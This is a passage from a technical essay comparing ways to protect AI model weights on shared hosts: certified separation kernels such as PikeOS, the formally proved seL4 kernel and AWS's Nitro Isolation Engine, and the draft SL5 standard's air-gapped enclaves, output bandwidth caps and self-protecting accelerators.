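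### PikeOS

Germany has continued to certify separation kernels. BSI (2018) certified PikeOS 4.2.2 on 64-bit x86, ARMv7 and ARMv8 processors at EAL3, with an added requirement for handling reported flaws. That certificate expired in December 2023.

BSI (2022) certified PikeOS 5.1.3 at EAL5 with several additions, the most important being AVA_VAN.5, the vulnerability analysis required at EAL6. The certificate covers certain 64-bit x86, ARMv8 and PowerPC processors and is valid until September 2027. Three other additions also come from EAL6 and concern matching the design to all the source code, managing changes, and securing SYSGO's development sites. The additions do not include EAL6's formal policy model, so PikeOS passed the vulnerability analysis with less mathematical evidence than EAL6 demands.

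SYSGO claims that PikeOS protects itself and other partitions even if the software in an ordinary partition is malicious. The laboratory, atsec, tested this by attacking the interfaces that such software can reach. Its evaluators sent hand-built messages to the PikeOS system software and made system calls directly, bypassing SYSGO's libraries and any checks in them. No attack succeeded. The evaluators ran these tests only on a PowerPC board, while SYSGO ran them on x86 and ARM and sent the logs to atsec. AI hosts normally use x86 or ARM processors, so the evidence for them is less direct, although all but one of the tests work the same way on every processor.

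The 2022 certificate does not cover the platform support package, which adapts the kernel to a particular circuit board, or any driver that runs inside the kernel. An AI host would need both, and both have enough privilege to break the isolation between partitions. BSI makes the integrator responsible for approving privileged code.

BSI also requires that the hardware, firmware and bootloader work correctly. On an AI host, this would include the UEFI firmware and any management controller that can interfere with the kernel. If software in an ordinary partition can use a DMA-capable device, the integrator must either switch DMA off or control it with an IOMMU whose driver PikeOS protects. BSI notes that PikeOS cannot guarantee the absence of side and covert channels because the hardware is imperfect. The integrator must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

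A later certificate covers some of the missing code. BSI (2023) certified PikeOS, again at EAL5 with AVA_VAN.5, for two small NXP processors with two and four cores. This evaluation included the platform support package, a hypervisor driver, a clock manager and a network driver. The certificate runs until September 2028. Another European vendor also has a certified separation kernel. atsec's *Common Criteria Certificates* lists the L4Re Secure Separation Kernel at EAL4+ under the European Union's scheme in April 2026.

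Other governments recognise only part of this work. The worldwide agreement covers PikeOS's certificates up to EAL2, and a European agreement covers them up to EAL4. Neither obliges another country to accept the result for AVA_VAN.5.

### DO-178C and accidental faults

Both kernels also have a background in aviation. Green Hills based its development process on DO-178B, the standard INTEGRITY-178B is named after. DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, assigns software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have on an aircraft. The levels are A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) and E (no safety effect). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, level D software 26 and level E software none.

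Many of the objectives concern tracing. Engineers link each system requirement to more detailed software requirements, then to the code that implements them and the tests that check them. They also trace the code back to the requirements and must remove or explain any code that corresponds to none, which makes an unintended function harder to overlook.

The engineers then measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

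Suppose that a kernel lets a partition write to a port if the partition owns the port and either it is a sampling port or its queue has room. Four tests meet the level A criterion:

| Test | Owns the port | Sampling port | Queue has room | Write allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in ownership, so they show that ownership affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for room in the queue, and tests 3 and 4 for the type of port. Level B would accept tests 1 and 2 alone, but those would miss a queue check that always returned true. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but level A needs only four. In general, *n* independent conditions need at least *n* + 1 tests, which keeps long decisions manageable to test.

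DO-178C also covers the tools engineers rely on. If a tool replaces a check a person would otherwise make, the company has to qualify it by producing evidence that it works. The strictest rules apply to tools that could introduce an error into the flight software, such as a code generator whose output nobody reviews. A tool that measures test coverage could only fail to reveal an error, so it needs less evidence. Compilers usually don't need to be qualified because the tests run on the compiled code.

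All this is good evidence against accidental failures, but an attacker can create conditions that the tests never include. In the port example, suppose the kernel reads a message's length from the sender's memory to check it, then reads it again when copying the message. On a multicore processor, another thread in the sending partition could increase the length between the two reads. The kernel would then copy more data than the port can hold and overwrite its own memory. All four tests would still pass, because none of them changes the length at that moment. This timing might never occur by accident in the life of an aircraft fleet, but an attacker can try for it millions of times a minute. Tool qualification has the same limit, because a compiler that an attacker had altered could pass every test and still insert a flaw that only the attacker knows how to trigger.

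Aviation authorities address deliberate interference separately, under DO-326A and its companion standards. DO-178C still helps security indirectly, because many attacks exploit ordinary programming mistakes and its methods remove a lot of them.

### Frozen versions and modular certification

Green Hills Software (2008) argued for the SKPP evaluation by comparing it with ordinary certificates. The SKPP required formal methods, complete functional test coverage and NSA penetration tests. EAL4+ requires evaluators to examine only a sample of the source code, though the company claimed that it did not require them to examine any. The case for the certified products is still much stronger than the case for an ordinary AI host, where nobody has tested every branch of the Linux kernel or matched its code to a complete design. Outside experts studied the designs of INTEGRITY-178B and PikeOS, assumed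 that programs inside the partitions might be hostile, and failed to break out of them. Researchers have since found flaws in products of this kind, but the evaluators examined these kernels much more closely than most software is ever examined.

The main objection is that a certificate covers one version on named hardware, while AI companies keep changing their drivers, firmware and accelerators. BSI limits PikeOS certificates to five years because attack methods improve, and it recommends reassessment more often, for example every year, when users need up-to-date results. If SYSGO releases an uncertified patch, users should ask it for a new certification and decide in the meantime whether to install the patch, which may mean choosing between a certified kernel with a known flaw and a repaired one that no laboratory has examined.

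Certification schemes have ways to handle change. The SKPP required vendors to plan how they would maintain a rating. sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* shows that in July 2009, less than a year after the first certificate, NIAP approved an update that moved the kernel to a processor card for the F-35 fighter, with a newer PowerPC chip. This was still an embedded card with the same processor family, a much smaller change than a move to an AI server would be.

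Two EU-funded projects tried to make such changes easier. EURO-MILS produced a protection profile for MILS operating systems, which Furgel and Saftig (2016) edited as *Multiple Independent Levels of Security* and which requires at least EAL5 with additions. Its successor, certMILS, worked on modular certification, in which a laboratory first evaluates the kernel against a base profile and records what the kernel guarantees and what it assumes. Later evaluators can reuse that work and concentrate on the board, the drivers and the applications, as long as they show that each assumption holds in the finished system. certMILS's *MILS Community Feedback on the Separation Kernel Protection Profile Draft* reports on applying the draft base profile to several kernels. However, BSI's PikeOS certificates from 2022 and 2023 don't claim conformance to any protection profile, so a buyer can't use a common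 profile to compare PikeOS with its competitors.

The 2023 PikeOS certificate, issued a year after the previous one, is a practical test of the modular idea. The hashes BSI lists show that the ARM kernel file is identical to the one it certified in 2022, so atsec could reuse earlier results and write new penetration tests for the hypervisor driver. It still had to review the added components, revisit SYSGO's development sites, and redo the testing and vulnerability analysis for the combined product.

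Modular certification therefore answers the objection for the kernel, which changes slowly, but much less well for the code around it. On an AI host, that code would include a platform support package for a large server, an IOMMU driver, and accelerator drivers that may contain millions of lines. By comparison, the 2023 evaluation added four small components for two embedded chips.

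## The case for a small proved core: seL4 and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

INTEGRITY-178B and PikeOS earned their certificates mainly through review and testing. Researchers at UNSW Sydney and the Australian research centre NICTA instead proved mathematically that the C code of seL4, their kernel of about 10,000 lines, does what its specification requires, and a computer checked every step of the proof. In June 2026 Amazon brought the same approach to its commercial cloud with the Nitro Isolation Engine.

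### Why a proof might be worth more than a certificate

Tests leave out conditions that an attacker can create, whereas a proof covers every input and state that its model can express. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) argues that users therefore don't have to trust the kernel's code, only the proof's assumptions and the hardware. If the assumptions hold and the hardware works correctly, the kernel can't overflow its stack, read outside an array or crash.

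Murray, Matichuk and colleagues point out in *seL4* that the Common Criteria don't require proofs about code, even at their highest level. INTEGRITY-178B's proof covers only a formal model, so a mistake in the C code could break the isolation without contradicting the proof, and a programmer could change the code without updating the model. The seL4 proof applies to the 8,830 lines of C themselves.

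Proofs also ease the problem of frozen versions. According to *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser 2025), seL4's developers accept a change to the main version only if the existing proofs still hold or someone updates them. The code and proofs are public, so a customer with a new release can rerun the proofs instead of waiting for a laboratory to evaluate it.

The method works only on small programs. Heiser estimates in a 2026 article that the effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. seL4 therefore leaves file systems, network software and drivers outside the kernel, as MILS kernels do. This structure helps even without a proof. Heiser's group studied Linux compromises rated critical and found that the structure would have eliminated 29% of them and made another 55% less than critical.

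### From specification to machine code

The proof starts from an abstract specification of what each system call should do, written for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks logical reasoning. The researchers treat both the specification *A* and the C code *C* as machines that move from state to state. Let execution(*M*, *s*, α) be the set of observable states that machine *M* can reach from state *s* through the sequence of steps α. The code refines the specification if, for every *s* and α,

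execution(*C*, *s*, α) ⊆ execution(*A*, *s*, α).

The C code never does anything that the specification rules out. The researchers could therefore prove security for the specification, which is much simpler, and apply the result to the code.

This shortcut can fail because a specification can leave a choice open for the code to settle, such as which of two free blocks of memory the kernel uses. Code that made the choice based on another partition's secret would still refine the specification, but it would leak the secret. Murray and colleagues therefore used a definition of security that fails whenever a partition can observe the outcome of an open choice. They found several such choices in seL4's specification, made the specification more exact, and then repaired the correctness proof to match.

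The original seL4 proof also depended on the compiler translating the C code correctly. An automatic tool now checks the compiler's output against the C code, so the compiler is no longer in the trusted computing base. Trustworthy Systems, the seL4 research group at UNSW, notes that this works if the compiler applies only moderate optimisation.

### What the information-flow theorem guarantees

In Murray and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls all the software in every partition and knows the kernel's code and configuration. The attacker's programs cooperate to learn something the flow policy keeps from them. This is a harsher assumption than the one in INTEGRITY-178B's security target, which is that programs with access to valuable data will be fairly trustworthy.

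The theorem is a form of intransitive noninterference called nonleakage. It compares two possible states of the machine, *s* and *t*. They look the same to partition *p* if they agree on everything *p* can read directly or learn through a system call. The function sources(*n*, *s*, *p*) collects the partitions that the policy allows to influence *p* during the next *n* steps, given the order in which they run. For all reachable states *s* and *t*, every partition *p* and every number of steps *n*, the theorem guarantees the following:

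If *s* and *t* agree on the scheduler's state and look the same to every partition in sources(*n*, *s*, *p*), then after *n* steps they still look the same to *p*.

On the example AI host, the policy allows W → G and G → R but not W → R. Suppose two states differ only in the weights in W's private memory. R must end up the same from either state if G runs and then R, without W running first, or if W runs and then R, without G running in between. If W, G and R run in that order, R may differ, because G could have forwarded something that depends on the weights. The theorem doesn't cover whether G should have forwarded it.

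Partitions in seL4 take turns on a fixed schedule that they are all allowed to know, so a partition can always work out that another has had its turn. Deleting actions, as ipurge does, would therefore make little sense for seL4. Nonleakage protects what the other partition holds and does, but not the fact that it ran.

The researchers proved nonleakage one step at a time, as in Rushby's method, with the scheduler as an additional permitted influence on every partition. They had to show that a switch between partitions leaves no trace of the old partition in the processor's registers or in a page of memory that all programs share. Sending a message was among the hardest cases because the kernel has to look at the receiving end of the channel to deliver the message, and the researchers had to show that nothing it finds there affects what the sender sees.

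### The configuration it requires

seL4 is a general-purpose kernel, and by default its programs can create, share and delete resources while they run. It controls access with capabilities, tokens that each give a program specific rights to one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel. At startup, the first program holds every capability. To make seL4 behave as a separation kernel, this program creates the partitions, gives each its capabilities, and then destroys itself. The theorem applies from that point on, under these conditions:

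- The capabilities must match the intended policy, and no partition may be able to pass capabilities to another.
- Only the timer may interrupt the processor. Drivers have to keep checking their devices for new data.
- Nobody may remove a channel between partitions. The setup program stores a spare copy of each shared capability where no partition can delete it.
- Devices may not use DMA.

The third condition came out of the proof work. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a partition that deletes its own capability can tell whether another partition still holds one. Murray and colleagues write that some of the channels they found surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The only substantial change to the C code was a new scheduler with fixed time slots for partitions. Since the kernel release *seL4 15.0.0* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2026),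 the setup program also sets this schedule, which makes the program's correctness more important.

Under these restrictions, a program can still allocate memory, start threads and exchange messages inside its own partition. A partition can hold a whole Linux system. seL4 can also act as a hypervisor. Each virtual machine gets its own monitor, an ordinary program that emulates the hardware the guest needs. A flaw in the monitor exposes only that virtual machine, because the monitor has no access to the others.

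### Which processors have which proofs

Researchers have to adapt the proofs to each processor architecture. The table combines *Verified Configurations*, the seL4 project's list of proved versions, with two other sources. One is the project's later announcement, in 2026, that the verification company Proofcraft had finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. The other is Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, which gives a fuller account of the compiler check on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V.

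| Processor | Code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled program checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm as hypervisor | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm as hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Integrity means that a partition can change only what its capabilities allow, and confidentiality is the property established by the information-flow theorem. An AI host with x86 processors would have a kernel proved to match its specification, but no proof that the specification protects confidentiality on that processor. The x86 proof also does not cover using the kernel as a hypervisor.

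A 64-bit Arm host would have the security proofs, but two other gaps would remain. seL4 can use an IOMMU, but no verified configuration covers it, and an AI host needs DMA. seL4 also runs on multicore machines, but the proofs apply only to a single processor core. seL4's *Development Roadmap* schedules the proof of a multicore design for completion in the third quarter of 2028.

### The AWS Nitro System

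Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, which it calls instances, on servers that unrelated customers may share. On a conventional server, according to the Confidential Compute Summit (2026), the hypervisor protects the hardware and firmware, provides virtual processors, disks and networks, and handles management. AWS has split up these jobs since 2017. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, describes the parts:

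- Nitro Cards handle storage, networking and other input and output. They are custom hardware, physically separate from the server's main processor.
- The Nitro Security Chip protects the server's firmware against unauthorised changes.
- The Nitro Hypervisor, on the main processor, is a minimal hypervisor that gives instances their memory and processor cores.

The hypervisor has no shell, remote login or interactive debugger, so AWS staff can't log in to a server. They work through administrative interfaces that check their identity, record each request and offer no way to read a customer's memory. AWS also states that its servers run only signed software from an authorised deployment service, and that no employee can put code on them directly. Wilson reports that the security company NCC Group reviewed the architecture in 2023 and affirmed AWS's claims.

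This design stops an administrator from copying the weights from a running server, but it relies on the signing and deployment process. A state that gained control of that process could install a hypervisor that reads customers' memory, and NCC's design review offers little protection against that.

The main difference from commercial hypervisors is what has to be trusted. KVM is part of the Linux kernel, so on an ordinary KVM server a flaw in any loaded Linux driver can expose every virtual machine. Xen and Microsoft's Hyper-V are separate, smaller hypervisors, but each normally relies for drivers and management on one privileged virtual machine, running Linux or Windows, which can usually access the others' memory. Nitro moves most of the driver and management work to the cards. However, the Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves* describes the Nitro Hypervisor as based on core KVM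 technology.

Nitro has more in common with a separation kernel, but the two serve different purposes:

| Feature | Separation kernel | Nitro System |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Fixed regions set before startup | Assigned when an instance starts, never shared between instances |
| Processor | Fixed time slots, often on a shared core | Cores reserved for one instance |
| Devices | Drivers inside partitions | Separate Nitro Cards |
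| Communication | Only the ports in the configuration | Networking through the Nitro Cards |
| Changes during operation | Few or none | Instances start, stop and move all the time |
| Administration | An integrator writes the configuration | Staff use logged interfaces without a login |

A separation kernel enforces a list of permitted flows between partitions, while Nitro is mainly meant to isolate customers from one another. A company that wanted partitions W, G and R on Nitro could rent three instances, but it would have to use network rules to control the flows between them. The security of the design would then depend on the Nitro cards, the network software and whoever can edit the rules.

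### The Nitro Isolation Engine

By 2025 the Nitro Hypervisor also contained device drivers, business logic and features specific to AWS, and it hadn't been designed for formal verification. Amazon's engineers so moved the code that isolates instances into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* presents the engine as an application of Rushby's separation kernel. The engine runs on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's 192-core Arm processor, and customers can't switch it off there.

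The engine runs beneath the hypervisor with more privilege. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) explains that the engine controls the second set of page tables, beneath the guest's own, which determines the physical memory each guest can reach. The hypervisor used to write those tables. It still decides which instances to create, what resources they get and when they run, but it has to send the engine a request for anything that touches a guest's state. The engine therefore also separates customers from Amazon's hypervisor.

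In outline, a request to give an instance more memory works like this:

1. The hypervisor chooses a block of physical memory for instance A.
2. It makes a hypercall, a request to the more privileged layer, that identifies the instance and the block.
3. The engine checks the request. To keep its integrity guarantee, it has to reject a block that holds another instance's private data.
4. If the request is valid, the engine adds the block to A's second set of page tables. It always wipes memory that an earlier guest used before another guest gets it.
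5. The engine returns a result code, and the hypervisor carries on.

An attacker who took over the hypervisor could send the engine any request, or deny service by sending none. To read a guest's memory, the attacker would also need a flaw in the engine, the hardware, or some path the engine doesn't control.

Amazon Science gives one real specification as an example. A guest can turn on one of its virtual processors with a request called PSCI_CPU_ON. If a virtual processor mistakenly requests this for itself, it must already be running, so the engine has to return the error AlreadyOn and leave the rest of the system unchanged. The formal version is long even for this simple case, because it has to describe the whole state and all the error checks that come first.

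### What Amazon proved

Amazon's engineers wrote the engine in μRust, a restricted part of the Rust programming language that leaves out features that are hard to reason about. Rust's rules already prevent many memory errors. In December 2025 Mulligan reported about 260,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs in Isabelle/HOL. When the engine went into service six months later, there were about 330,000. Amazon compares this with the scale of seL4, although Heiser puts the seL4 proofs at well over a million lines today. These line counts measure the amount of work and don't show how strong the proved results are.

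For each operation, the engineers wrote a contract with a precondition, which must hold before the operation starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. They then worked backwards through the code to find the weakest precondition, the least restrictive requirement that still guarantees the right outcome. For the expression *x* + *y*, it is that the sum must fit in the space available for it. The last step is to prove that the contract's precondition implies the weakest one. These proofs establish three properties together:

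- Functional correctness: the operation does exactly what its specification requires, and it always finishes.
- Absence of runtime errors: the engine never stops because of an unexpected value.
- Memory safety: the engine never reads or writes outside the memory it should use.

Confidentiality and integrity needed a separate proof. The engineers described the engine's behaviour as a sequence of indivisible steps and linked it to the contracts by refinement, much as the seL4 researchers linked their specification to C. Integrity means that an operation on one virtual machine doesn't change another's private state. Confidentiality means that if an observer can't tell two states apart before a step, it can't tell the resulting states apart either.

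Amazon Science illustrates confidentiality with two machines whose public registers match but whose private registers differ. An observer sees only the public register. If a program sets the public register to 1 only when the private register holds a certain value, the public registers no longer match, and the observer has learned something about the private one. The proof shows that the engine's verified operations never leak a guest's data this way, except where the model permits a guest to release information.

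The engine also has to handle requests from many cores at once, which seL4's proofs don't yet cover. Mulligan reports that Amazon proved the engine's locks and similar coordination code with two other tools, Iris and Verus. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes Verus, which automatically checks Rust code against a mathematical specification. A multicore system needs correct locks, but they don't guarantee that the whole system is correct. Amazon Science left its explanation of how the main proof treats concurrent code to a later article.

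### What the proof leaves out

At launch, Saidi wrote in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the verification covered only the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues gave a more exact list for the 2026 conference on interactive theorem proving: the proof covers the core hypercalls for managing virtual machines, guest power management, various utility hypercalls, and some of the code that handles aborts, which are the processor's reports of failed memory accesses.

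The proof doesn't yet cover the management of PCI devices, which include an AI host's network cards and accelerators. Saidi describes the engine as controlling access to devices, and a flaw in that code could let a device read the wrong guest's memory even if every theorem held. Chong and colleagues also list the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers interrupts to guests, as future work. Amazon plans to extend the proof to both.

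The properties that Chong and colleagues list don't cover timing leaks. As Amazon Science describes the model, its indivisible steps have no duration that an observer could measure. AWS relies on other measures against timing leaks, mainly the reserved cores, which it says keep instances from sharing the smallest caches.

Amazon assumes that the compiler and the hardware are correct, as Murray and colleagues did in their original work. The seL4 researchers have since removed the compiler assumption on two architectures, so on those their proof extends to the compiled code that the processor runs.

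The biggest gap for model weights is that Amazon's launch announcements don't mention the engine on any instance with GPUs or Trainium, Amazon's own accelerator. The engine arrived on Graviton5 instances, beginning with the general-purpose M9g and M9gd. AWSInsider (2024) reports that AWS's ban on operator access does cover instances with Trainium, Inferentia and several types of GPU, and that AWS names model weights among the data the ban should protect. That ban is based on the design of the Nitro System, and the engine's proof doesn't cover it.

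AWS's newer sandboxes don't fill the gap either. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) describes a service that uses AWS's Firecracker software to give each workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A sandbox can't directly access a GPU, so it couldn't run a model on one, though it might suit research tools that need only the model's answers.

### The reply from the certification side

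Supporters of certification can answer that a proof covers a model of a computer, while attackers work on the real machine. The proof's builders concede much of this. Trustworthy Systems writes that seL4's confidentiality proof assumes the hardware model includes every relevant channel, an assumption the group knows is false. Heiser adds that no guarantee holds if the hardware is faulty or comes under an attack such as Rowhammer, which changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells.

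Murray and colleagues give an example of how a proof can miss a leak. Suppose engineers move seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, and forget to make the kernel clear them when it switches partitions. One partition could then read data that the previous one left in those registers. The proof might still pass, because its model doesn't include them. A tester could find the leak in minutes by writing a value to the registers in one partition and looking for it in another.

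The evaluation of INTEGRITY-178B examined this kind of detail, including the card's cache and PCI bus. Evaluators also check the configuration tools and the vendor's sites, which a proof about code does not cover. Because people write the specifications, a team can also produce a valid proof of the wrong property. In a keynote abstract for the 2026 seL4 summit, Anjana Rajan warned that a system can remain unpredictable even if every component behaves as proved.

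However, this is a reason to test a proved kernel, not to choose a tested one without a proof. Testing can miss flaws in both the code and the hardware, while a proof rules out flaws in the code to the extent that its specification is right. Murray and colleagues expected evaluators to spend their time on the proof's assumptions and on timing channels instead of searching the C code for mistakes. Saidi likewise calls testing and proof complementary, and Amazon tests the engine as well as proving it.

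The stronger argument for certification is that outsiders check the system. Outside laboratories and an NSA team examined INTEGRITY-178B, and anyone can check seL4's public proofs and question their assumptions. Amazon, however, wrote the engine, its specification and its proof. NCC Group's review came three years before the engine entered service. At launch, Saidi said that Amazon planned to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. An AI company that wanted to rely on the engine would need that inspection, preferably by people who also attack a real Graviton5 server.

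## The case for separate machines and self-protecting accelerators

Certificates and proofs are ways to make a shared kernel more trustworthy. The other two positions, separate machines and accelerators that protect themselves, are meant to reduce how much depends on that kernel. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for both.

### The draft and its status

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Its draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features, and adds guidance to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of numbered security requirements, called controls.

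The draft's main use case is a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This assumption shapes the whole design, because a model used only by the company's staff and systems doesn't need an internet connection.

Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 Task Force's standard, though according to the acknowledgements this doesn't imply endorsement. The Task Force updated the web edition on 4 June 2026 but kept the version number at 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*).

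Following the draft is voluntary, but governments are starting to set their own requirements. *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (Nee) describes an Illinois law that, from January 2027, will require large AI developers to protect weights against theft and tampering. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the US government should treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility and not leave it to the companies.

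### The air gap, the enclave and the bandwidth cap

The argument for separate machines starts from Rushby's premise that a separation kernel is a cheaper imitation of them. An AI company may not need the imitation, because it already buys servers in bulk, and a program that plots results can run on an ordinary server without accelerators.

The outer boundary in the draft is the SL5 Network, where the company develops, trains and internally uses its models. The network is air-gapped, so it has no connection to any outside network. Under the guidance for control SC-7, "external network connections are prohibited to prevent unauthorized access and exfiltration". The network can still include several sites, such as remote offices, connected by encrypted links.

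Weight Enclaves form a second boundary inside this network, around the systems that need direct access to the weights for training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability. Under control SC-32, they "constitute separate physical and logical domains within the SL5 Network". Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided how far apart those domains must be, and list separate racks, rooms and buildings as options.

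An enclave machine runs only programs on an approved list, and someone has to test and cryptographically sign each program before it is added. The draft also bans interactive coding environments in the enclave, such as notebooks where a researcher types code and immediately sees the result. A researcher studying a model's internals would have to write the analysis elsewhere and get it tested and signed before running it.

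The rules are looser in the rest of the SL5 Network, where researchers can run code that hasn't been through full human review. AI models can also write and run experiments there, inside confined physical or virtual machines. The draft therefore accepts software partitioning for untrusted research code, but only on the side of the boundary that has no direct access to the weights.

Programs outside an enclave can still send requests to the model and receive answers, so an attacker could try to hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Control SC-7(10) limits the damage by requiring hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave. With a cap of about 250 kilobits per second, copying out the example model's terabyte would take a year. The draft doesn't set a figure, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the threat.

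In the earlier example with partitions W, G and R, W would become a group of machines inside the enclave, R would run outside it, and G would sit at the boundary. The flow policy would stay the same, but G's task would be easier because the cap limits the loss even if G fails to distinguish hidden data from an ordinary answer and nobody notices the theft.

The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output the company needs, and the draft calls for other controls if they aren't. It suggests several ways to save bandwidth:

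- Remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.
- Combine results inside the enclave and send out only the summary.
- Send out a high-level experiment plan and let a less capable model outside the enclave carry it out.
- Move programs that need a lot of data into the enclave.

The last option conflicts with keeping the enclave's software minimal, because each tool moved inside adds code that someone must test and sign.

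No network link may join two enclaves directly, so large transfers between them must go on encrypted disks. The cap doesn't apply to disks, so they rely on encryption, physical safeguards and a rule that two authorised people must approve sensitive operations on the weights.

Some secrets are too small for a cap on outgoing data to protect. In *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. RAND recommends dividing up such knowledge so that few people or systems hold all of it. The cap doesn't prevent sabotage either, because an attacker who only wants to alter the weights doesn't have to send anything out.

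### What enclave machines still share

Physical separation keeps R away from W but doesn't divide the software inside W. An enclave server still needs an operating system and an accelerator driver. It probably also runs programs that don't need the weights, such as log collectors and job schedulers. If it runs ordinary Linux, a flaw in the kernel or the driver could give any of these programs access to the weights.

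Supporters of separate machines reply that an attacker must first get malicious code approved and signed, or find a flaw in approved code that some input can trigger, and that even then the cap limits how much data can leave. The cap is a strong defense against theft of the whole model. The approval requirement is weaker, because the SL5 adversary has years to plant a subtle flaw in a library that passes every test. Neither reply addresses an attacker who uses the kernel to corrupt the model.

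The company could also move the logging and scheduling programs to other machines, but the driver has to stay on the computer that contains the accelerator. A separation kernel could then isolate the driver from whatever else remains there, supplementing the physical separation.

The design also makes work slower and less convenient. Thiergart said in 2025 that the strict compartments typical of government security programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that few of their engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. She also listed inference as an open question, since it might not be able to continue at all under SL5. The 2026 draft allows inference for internal use. But a company can't serve the public over the internet from an air-gapped network, so the weights of a model it offers to the public need some other protection.

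### The accelerator as its own security domain

Self-protecting accelerators could provide that protection, because they are designed for a host that an attacker already controls. On an ordinary server, the host's driver determines which parts of the accelerator's memory the host can read. Under control SC-49, the accelerator determines this instead, and the host cannot override it. NIST explains that hardware enforcement has "greater strength of mechanism" than software enforcement.

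For this to help, the weights must stay encrypted all the way from storage to the chip. The draft's controls imply roughly these steps:

1. During manufacture, the maker puts a secret identity key into the accelerator. The chip stores this and other keys where the host can't read them.
2. The accelerator sends a signed statement of its identity and firmware to whoever controls the weights. They check this attestation before they send anything sensitive.
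3. The host copies the encrypted weights from storage into the accelerator's memory.
4. The accelerator removes the host's access to that memory and then decrypts the weights.
5. After the computation, the accelerator encrypts the results before it lets the host read them.

The order of the fourth step matters. If the chip decrypted the weights first, a hostile host could read them before losing access.

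If all this works, the host's kernel, hypervisor and driver are no longer part of the trusted computing base for the secrecy of the weights, so nobody has to certify them or prove them correct for that purpose. A hostile host can still prevent the model from running.

Some companies are already working on the second step. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a proposal by the company OPAQUE that would tie weights to approved hardware. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips.

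### Ascend-CC and composition attacks

Thiergart and colleagues name *Ascend-CC* (2024) as a promising example of this approach. It is a research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators that does not require trusting the host's processor. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues describe a later version in *GUARDAIN*. They built it on an Ascend 910A by changing the firmware and software but not the hardware.

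The host still loads the model and queues the work, but it handles weights, prompts and answers only in encrypted form. When the host asks the chip to run the model, the chip's firmware removes the host's access to the relevant memory, and stops if this fails. The firmware also rejects any request to place an output in memory that is already in use. Otherwise, the host could give the weights' location as the place for the answer, and the chip would release the weights as output.

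The design must also handle what the draft standard calls composition attacks, in which an attacker combines permitted operations to leak data. An accelerator runs a model as a list of tasks, each using a small program called an operator. A simple job might copy two tables of numbers onto the chip, multiply them, and copy the result back. A hostile host could insert another copy task that moves part of the weights into the area for results. Every operator in the new list has a valid signature, so checking the operators one at a time would not reveal the attack.

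Dhar and colleagues therefore check the whole task list. The model's owner uses a secret key to compute a message authentication code, a kind of fingerprint, over the operators in their correct order. The party that sends the prompts vouches for this code and for the memory addresses where the operators should be. The chip compares both with what the host loaded, and decrypts the weights only if they match. By then the host can no longer access or change the task list.

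The draft standard also suggests merging many operations into a single program, called a fused kernel, and verifying that it can't leak data. (Here a kernel is a program for an accelerator, not the core of an operating system.) A company could do this without the chip manufacturer's help, but its own software would become more complicated.

Both defences suit work that follows the same steps every time, such as answering prompts. For training, Dhar and colleagues compile a fixed list of steps in advance, covering the whole cycle of computing an error and adjusting the weights. Interpretability researchers change their computations constantly, and each change would need new approval. The draft lists as an open question whether these defences are feasible for such workloads.

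Once a model had loaded, the prototype generally added less than 0.1% to the running time for Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. It added about 16% for a much smaller model with very short prompts, because encryption made up more of the total work. Loading also took longer, since the chip had to check and decrypt the model first.

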